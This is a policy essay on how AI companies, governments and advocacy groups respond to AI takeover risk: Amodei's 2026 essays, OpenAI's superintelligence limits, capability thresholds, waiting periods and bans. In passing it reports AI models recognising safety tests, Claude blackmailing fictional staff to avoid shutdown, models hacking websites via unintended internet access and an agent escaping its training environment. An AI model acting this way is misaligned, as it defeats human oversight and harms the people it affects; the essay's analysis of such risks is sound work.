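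A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, whereas a model that helps a novice make a weapon has no reason to hide its knowledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Training may have taught models only to do well on the alignment benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that ordinary measurement is getting harder too. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

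Even visible misbehaviour can go unnoticed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past records after the events at OpenAI.

The last assumption is that the company will stop when its policy requires it to. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI had already crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst, said that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in a model after GPT-5.6-Sol. Treating uncertainty this way is sensible because the company then has to show that a model is safe. But the company would have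 to stop during training, before it has a product to withhold, and the people deciding would be those with the most to lose from a delay.

If-then commitments therefore suit a scenario in which a takeover builds up over a year or more and early models are too weak to deceive their testers. In the decision model of the previous section, good tests raise w, the chance of a usable warning. Scher and colleagues, however, argue that no reliable sign marks the last safe moment. Someone who agrees with them will see a threshold as permission to continue development until it is too late.

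### Why gradual disempowerment crosses no threshold

A capability threshold measures what a model can do, while gradual disempowerment depends on what people hand over to it. A model could write reports as well as an average civil servant, at far lower cost, and still stay below every threshold described above because it cannot design a weapon or speed up AI research. Suppose one ministry uses it to draft letters and another uses it to decide benefit claims. Ten years later, few officials might understand how either ministry reaches its decisions. No test before release could detect this loss, because it would come from how the ministries used the model, not from a change in the model itself.

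A company could add a threshold for the share of decisions that institutions delegate to its models. This would measure society's use of the models rather than their capabilities, and cancelling the next training run would not restore the knowledge officials had lost by delegating decisions. Customers could also switch to a rival's model. Google DeepMind's framework has a level for harmful manipulation, which could weaken people's influence over their own choices, but it treats manipulation as a form of misuse.

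The threshold for automated research comes closest to detecting a gradual loss of human control. If AI takes over most of the work in a laboratory, the staff gradually lose influence over its direction, and faster progress may be a sign of this. But Anthropic's threshold concerns only the speed of progress, so a laboratory that handed its decisions to AI without getting any faster would not cross it.

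### Commitments that companies can rewrite

The best argument for these frameworks is that a company can adopt one without waiting for a legislature, and lawmakers can then copy the parts that work. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that applies parts of its framework to the Californian and European rules. The frameworks also lead companies to publish information. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because they contain alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose.

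Critics reply that companies rewrite their rules when those rules start to constrain them. OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's 2025 revision left room to release even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between February and July 2026. Some revisions may have improved the definitions, but each also gave the company a chance to move a limit its models were approaching.

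Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously risky model even if it technically stays below the threshold. He accepts that companies will never write strict rules if they can never relax them, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. This standard is fair because a threshold written in 2023 was partly a guess, and a company that could not correct it would have to follow it even after finding it was wrong. But a company under pressure to release a model can easily mistake an inconvenient rule for a bad one.

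Outside evaluators could make such changes harder to excuse. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and that the framework never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let in embedded evaluators, but an evaluator can only report that a company has crossed a red line, and the company still decides how to respond.

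Either commercial interest or fear of an AI takeover would lead a company to include a clause about competitors, so these clauses do not show which motive the companies had. A company that sincerely believed pausing alone was useless would also ask governments to restrain every developer, including itself, while one that only wanted to avoid restrictions would just remove its own promise to pause.

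## What frontier AI companies ask of governments

In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies asked governments to slow all AI developers down, a request a company can make even if it thinks pausing alone is useless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left the fullest record, publishing four long essays between January and November. He asked for stricter rules each time and explained why. His list of dangers stayed nearly the same over the year, so the essays show how much a person's proposals can change without a new threat model.

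### January: disclosure before restriction

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei imagines 50 million AI "geniuses" appearing in a data centre around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The AIs might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, and a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful AIs could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and rapid change could destabilise society in other ways. These fears, all stated openly, cover sudden takeover, misuse and decisive strategic advantage, and overlap with gradual disempowerment.

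He disagrees with MIRI about AI takeover. He thinks the usual argument, that training on many tasks inevitably teaches an AI to seek power, is a loose conceptual story that people mistake for proof. He says models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text and do not pursue one fixed goal. But he accepts the weaker claim that models behave unpredictably and that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive.

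Some of his evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In one, the company's model, Claude, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. In another, it cheated during training despite instructions not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and became destructive in other ways.

He asked governments for laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices, with exemptions for smaller companies. He thought stronger rules should wait until there is better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write useful rules. He argued that regulation burdens people who doubt the risk and may be right, and that a law requiring pointless tests would cause a backlash against safety legislation in general.

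This is preparatory governance, which depends on warnings that people can trust. The same essay gives reason to doubt such warnings, because it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that a model became more misaligned when researchers altered it to believe nobody was evaluating it.

### June: testing models like aircraft

By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main evidence in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

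He proposed to regulate frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

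Amodei wanted the law to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had a direct interest in this. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days that June, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

Mythos is better evidence for some of these proposals than for others. A model that can hack is dangerous in the hands of criminals, and a check before release can keep it from them. Mythos is weaker evidence that AI will escape human control, and a check before release would come too late if an AI escaped during its developer's own tests. Amodei expected that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he did not want to design them before the danger became clearer.

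He also conceded that politics had influenced his earlier requests. He wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough but "felt like all that was possible" while most officials saw AI as a more mundane technology. In January, he had instead defended limited rules on their merits. Both explanations may be true, but someone who knew only which laws Anthropic supported in 2025 would have underestimated its chief executive's fears.

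The June essay proposes more familiar policies for slower dangers. For job losses, Amodei suggests better statistics, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. To prevent abuses by the state, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance. He fears both a takeover and mass unemployment and proposes a separate remedy for each, much as Kasirzadeh recommends.

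The same month, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI builds itself*, which uses public benchmarks and internal data to show that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. According to the paper, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor, had not yet happened and was not inevitable, but could come before most institutions were ready for it. Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

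Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Another critic, Giansiracusa, thought the increase in AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports the company's claim of acceleration, but it does not show that AI can design a successor alone.

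### September and November: evaluators and a speed limit

By September, Amodei wanted to slow the technology itself, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
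- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where such agreements raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and the United States would keep its export controls on chips for China.

Embedded evaluators make up for a weakness in the June plan. They can see a model misbehave long before its release and notice when a company tests carelessly.

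At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the steps into an outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. The government could stop training and internal use as well as public release.

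The June plan had given the government power only once a company deployed a model. The change matters for a takeover scenario because a ban on release would not stop an AI from gaining control of its developer's research, which is how Cotra thinks a takeover might begin.

The outline would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait. A law against all self-improvement would forbid routine work, since companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently. Amodei intends the wait to separate such work from an AI building its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt.

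Anthropic will follow a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

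### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

His first reason assumes that the country leading in AI will dominate. In June, Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind would be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shared chips among its members and denied them to adversaries. This reason is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a pause that China also accepts and inspectors can verify. Amodei's case against an agreed halt therefore depends mostly on his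 other two reasons.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with him about the third. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on its behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

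Lifland and Amodei both want to keep China from winning a race. They propose opposite policies mainly because Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. This criticism is fair to Part 2, but Amodei explains his optimism at some length in the January essay, where he describes training methods that give a model a stable character and tools that let researchers look for hidden motives inside it.

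### How much time a waiting period buys

Researchers keep working with the previous model during a waiting period, so the total delay is much shorter than the waits added together.

Suppose that each new model requires as much research as a laboratory now does in 160 days, and that each model doubles the speed of research once the laboratory is allowed to use it. The table shows how many days each model would take to produce. The numbers are only an illustration.

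| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Second | 80 | 87 | 110 |
| Third | 40 | 47 | 70 |
| Fourth | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| Fifth | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| Sixth | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 315 | 348 | 430 |

With a 60-day wait, for example, the laboratory spends the first 60 days of work on the second model at the old speed. That leaves 100 days' worth of research, which takes 50 days at double speed. The wait most affects the last models, which would otherwise arrive within days of each other. Even so, each model takes less time than the one before. The longer wait delays the sixth model by 115 days, and the shorter wait delays it by 33.

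A much more detailed model produces forecasts of similar size. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

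In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would give safety research "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait gives it about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, an image much like MIRI's car in the fog.

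A short wait could still be useful as practice. Lifland welcomes it for this reason, but wants a longer one and has more confidence in caps on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei puts more emphasis on blocking models that reach a capability threshold before safety has caught up. His approach requires reliable tests of capability and safety, and a cap on computing power requires accurate information about how many chips there are and what they are used for.

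### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, the same day as Amodei's proposal. The OpenAI proposal, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

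Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In MIRI's scenario, the danger instead comes from an AI with the wrong aims, so a reliable method of alignment would remove the main reason for a halt. OpenAI's reason for limits would remain, because people who cannot understand an obedient system's advice cannot easily check it or know when to overrule it. This resembles gradual disempowerment more than sudden takeover, but that is an inference, since Altman and Brockman do not specify in this passage how fast people would lose control.

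A limit on capability would address only part of that scenario, because governments and companies could still hand too many decisions to models below the limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, if the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

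A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If that probability rises to one in ten, its perplexity falls to ten, so lower scores are better. In practice, models predict fragments of words, and companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and a common unit.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute thresholds because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Like them, though, it may miss improvements made after the main training run. It also does not measure how far a model exceeds people at research, persuasion or hacking, which matters because OpenAI's proposed limits are set relative to human ability.

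The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because every later safeguard relies on noticing bad behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute's December findings suggest that monitoring is already getting harder. However, Constantin points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that did not. A government would need these answers to turn the proposal into law.

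OpenAI cites its own conduct as evidence of good faith. After an agent escaped from a training environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out a similar position that month. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary, but thinks that only broader measures, including international coordination, can enforce safety standards.

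OpenAI does not want AI development to halt. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they argue that competition among companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Anthropic's Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but he emphasizes the risk of a race to the bottom more, in which commercial pressure makes every company less careful. Both companies say shared rules are needed because careful developers would otherwise fall behind.

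### Other companies, the United Nations and the White House

Parekh reports that the heads of three rival companies, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, publicly backed Amodei's September essay the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

It is hard to tell from their support for a slowdown which disaster they expect. Google DeepMind's safety framework groups automated AI research with misalignment and also covers misuse, which suggests that the company takes both kinds of danger seriously. At xAI, Elon Musk's endorsement could reflect fear of a takeover, but it would also make commercial sense for a company that trails Anthropic and would like it to slow down.

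At the UN Security Council on September 23, Altman urged countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, came six days later. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

These measures suit a danger that builds inside a known company over weeks or months. An evaluator with access to internal records might notice, as some of OpenAI's staff did before the July attack, that agents were sending one another messages, and could make sure the warning reached the right people. Shared standards would help other companies look for the same behaviour.

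A voluntary accord would help less in a fast takeover, or against a company that ignored its evaluators, because it would give officials no power to stop a training run. It would not bind developers that did not join. Evaluators in AI companies are also badly placed to detect gradual disempowerment, which would happen mostly in the ministries, banks and other organisations that use AI.

### Commercial interest and Anthropic's replies

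Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

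Karpf argues that the industry cannot police itself, however sincere its leaders are. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to supervisors backed by government penalties. This was a good objection to Anthropic's voluntary scheme. The November outline partly addresses it because it would let the government block training, but Congress would first have to pass such a law.

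A leading company may gain from rules that preserve its lead, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not mean giving up commercial advantage. But the waiting period he proposes would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than existing ones. Depending on how officials define that threshold, it could burden the leader most, because a follower could keep using models that only matched existing ones. This is some evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger.

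The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had adopted the wait he recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to investors, who want new models quickly. A company that believed in the danger but thought it was useless to hold back alone might also choose a short wait until the law restricted its rivals too.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress proposed weaker oversight than Amodei had asked for in his June essay. The essay called for evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects, and for a power to block models that posed "unacceptable risks". Politico published the bill's confidential text on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only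 by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill was weaker than what Amodei had publicly requested four months earlier. Anthropic may have thought Congress would pass nothing stronger, or may have preferred lighter rules once they had a chance of becoming law. Neither explanation requires a change in its threat model, and Amodei's stated fears had grown in the meantime.

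The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June framework, had favoured a narrow override that left matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He cited urgency as his reason. The timing suggests that the reaction to the leak also influenced him.

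On November 18, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the fact that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they did not all share the same catastrophe scenario.

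Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in Part 2, twelve days later. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

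Mowshowitz replies that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others without being in first place, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. Who is right depends on whether Anthropic's safety practices are good enough to control a superintelligence. If they are, spreading them may justify faster progress. Mowshowitz believes they aren't, in which case rivals who copy them will reach superintelligence sooner and still be unprepared for it.

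Two of Amodei's November requests would expose Anthropic to further costs. One would let states add stricter safety rules, and the other would keep a company liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if it obeyed the federal law. A company that wanted legislation mainly for protection would ask Congress to block stricter state rules and to shield companies that obey the federal law from liability. The revised bill will show whether Anthropic asks Congress for either of Amodei's two requests.

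## Advocacy organisations compared by the scenarios they assume

Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow AI down while they go on building it, and their commercial interests make their motives hard to judge. Campaign groups have no models to sell, but even those that fear the same disaster make different demands. Some groups that warn of human extinction want a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, while others have worked for safety rules in a single American state.

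### Six platforms

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. PauseAI (2024), a grassroots protest movement, would halt development earlier, at any general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Under its proposal, all members of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve releases and larger training runs. PauseAI suggests that approval might start at a billion parameters, which would cover models small enough to run on a phone.

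PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever solve alignment, in which case the pause would be permanent. It wants even a safe superintelligence to be under strong democratic control, because it thinks such a system would be too powerful for one company or country. PauseAI evidently fears concentrated power as well as misaligned AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, advocates both a ban on superintelligence and a programme to protect human work and agency. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, rejects a voluntary moratorium and proposes deterrence by sabotage.

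The center's lobbying arm also co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on critical harms. Encode, which began as a student movement, co-sponsored it too and later backed SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Encode also campaigns on present harms such as deepfakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports and against federal attempts to override state AI laws.

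| Organisation | Main demand | Harm to prevent | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Worldwide ban on superintelligence | Human extinction | Stated |
| PauseAI | Treaty against training beyond GPT-4 | Uncontrolled AI, or AI that one company or country controls | Stated |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban, plus protection of human work and agency | Loss of control, and the replacement of people | Stated |
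| Center for AI Safety | Deterrence between states, and safety rules for developers | Extinction, misuse and war | Stated |
| Encode | Transparency and safety laws | Severe misuse and accidents, and present harms | Inferred |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Export controls, and freedom for states to regulate | Misuse, accidents and a foreign lead | Inferred |

The next table gives each group's answers to the five questions from the opening section. Inferred answers are in italics. The row for the Center for AI Safety is based on Hendrycks's strategy.

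| Organisation | Speed | Cause | Usable warning | Reversible | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | *Fast* | AI that escapes oversight | *Unreliable* | No | Development |
| PauseAI | Possibly a sudden jump | AI, or whoever controls it | Tests alone are not enough | *No* | Training and release |
| Future of Life Institute | *Sudden and gradual* | AI systems and the companies behind them | Yes, from recent incidents | *Hardly* | Development, release and use |
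| Center for AI Safety | Fast once AI automates research | Misaligned AI, states, terrorists | Yes, if rivals can observe each other | No | Training, and access to chips |
| Encode | *Mixed* | *Companies and users* | *Yes, from incidents* | *Mostly* | *Release and use* |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | *Mixed* | *Companies, criminals, rival states* | *Yes, from incidents* | *Mostly* | *Chip exports, release and use* |

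The inferences about Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation are weak, because people who fear a takeover may also settle for modest laws if nothing stronger can pass.

### ControlAI's route from extinction to prohibition

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has the simplest argument of the six platforms. It defines superintelligent AI as systems that can threaten national security on their own, escape human oversight and destabilise relations between states. Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have warned of an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war, yet several developers are competing to build such systems. A country that banned superintelligence only at home would still be exposed to systems built abroad. ControlAI therefore wants governments to negotiate an international "trust but verify" ban.

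The warnings show that informed people take extinction seriously, but they don't establish how likely it is. The definition also partly settles, without argument, whether such a system should be built. Because it includes escape from oversight, nobody could defend building one, and the disagreement shifts to whether a particular system would fit the definition.

In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because no state gains if anyone develops a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This follows if governments believe that control would fail. President Trump, who uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’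 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A leader who expects the winner to stay in control has no reason to accept Browne's argument.

ControlAI calls many AI systems benign and describes its draft British bill as "surgical". Its founder, Miotti, once favoured a broader measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a 2023 paper in which Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on the computing power used for advanced AI. A narrow ban does less harm if the fear of takeover is mistaken, but it does even less to prevent gradual disempowerment than MIRI's halt would.

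ControlAI briefs legislators one at a time and tells them plainly about the risk of extinction. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, and that more than 110 British lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. In June, Canadian legislators joined the group's campaign for a treaty. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Conservative MPs, several senators, and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed for the party's members.

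An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared this recruitment with eight other British campaigns. It judged further funding to be probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction risk seriously, and credited ControlAI with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons in March 2026. These results show that legislators will put their names to a frightening scenario, though doing so is easier for them than voting to restrict a large industry would be.

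### The Future of Life Institute's two scenarios

FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. The preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction.

The condition of public support suggests a concern beyond AI takeover. Someone worried only about a takeover would lift the ban once scientists had solved the control problem. Requiring public support as well makes sense if a controllable superintelligence could still take away people's work or their say in how they live.

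Another explanation is the breadth of the coalition. The first signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. People this different are unlikely to share one threat model, and a short text whose preamble lists several fears lets each of them sign for a different reason.

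The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* sets out the slower scenario in full. Its preamble, reprinted in Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, describes a "race to replace" in which AI first replaces people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power gathers in unaccountable institutions and their machines. This is gradual disempowerment, though the preamble does not use the term. Companies drive the process, which does not require any AI to rebel.

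The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* lists 33 principles under five themes: human control, concentration of power, human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of companies. Mandatory "bot-or-not" labels would let people know when they are dealing with a machine, so they could still choose a human. Denying AI legal personhood would keep machines from holding rights in their own name. Criminal liability for executives in cases of egregious harm would make a person answerable for decisions that a company had handed to its software.

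These measures would apply when people use AI, while the prohibition would apply before anyone builds the most capable systems. Kasirzadeh recommends a similar division between abrupt and accumulating risks. Each part also makes up for gaps in the other. Labels and liability would still be useful if superintelligence proves impossible or easy to control. A ban alone would do little for a translator who had lost her clients to existing models. The Declaration is weaker on this point than its preamble suggests, because customers who know that a translation came from a machine can still choose it for its lower price.

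FLI's demands grew more specific after the Hugging Face attack. In 2023 it had asked for a six-month pause. In September 2026, its president, Aguirre, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He argued that companies had already lost control of their products. FLI thus treats the incident as a warning that governments can still act on, whereas ControlAI bases its case on a danger that might give no second chance.

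### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, turned the demand for a ban into legislation on March 25, 2026, when he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) for a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill cites both FLI's 2023 letter and its Statement on Superintelligence, which makes the group's influence on the text unusually easy to trace.

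Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, then announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and published its full text on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.

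The definition changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the later text sets a higher bar. It defines a superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty.

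The bill has four main parts:

- Nobody may build or deploy a superintelligence. This ban is permanent.
- Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six listed traits include the capacity to automate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.
- Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set clear rules.
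- After that, companies need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They must submit plans before development and obtain approval before release.

The department would be cabinet-level, with a board of experts to advise it. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department on international bans. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

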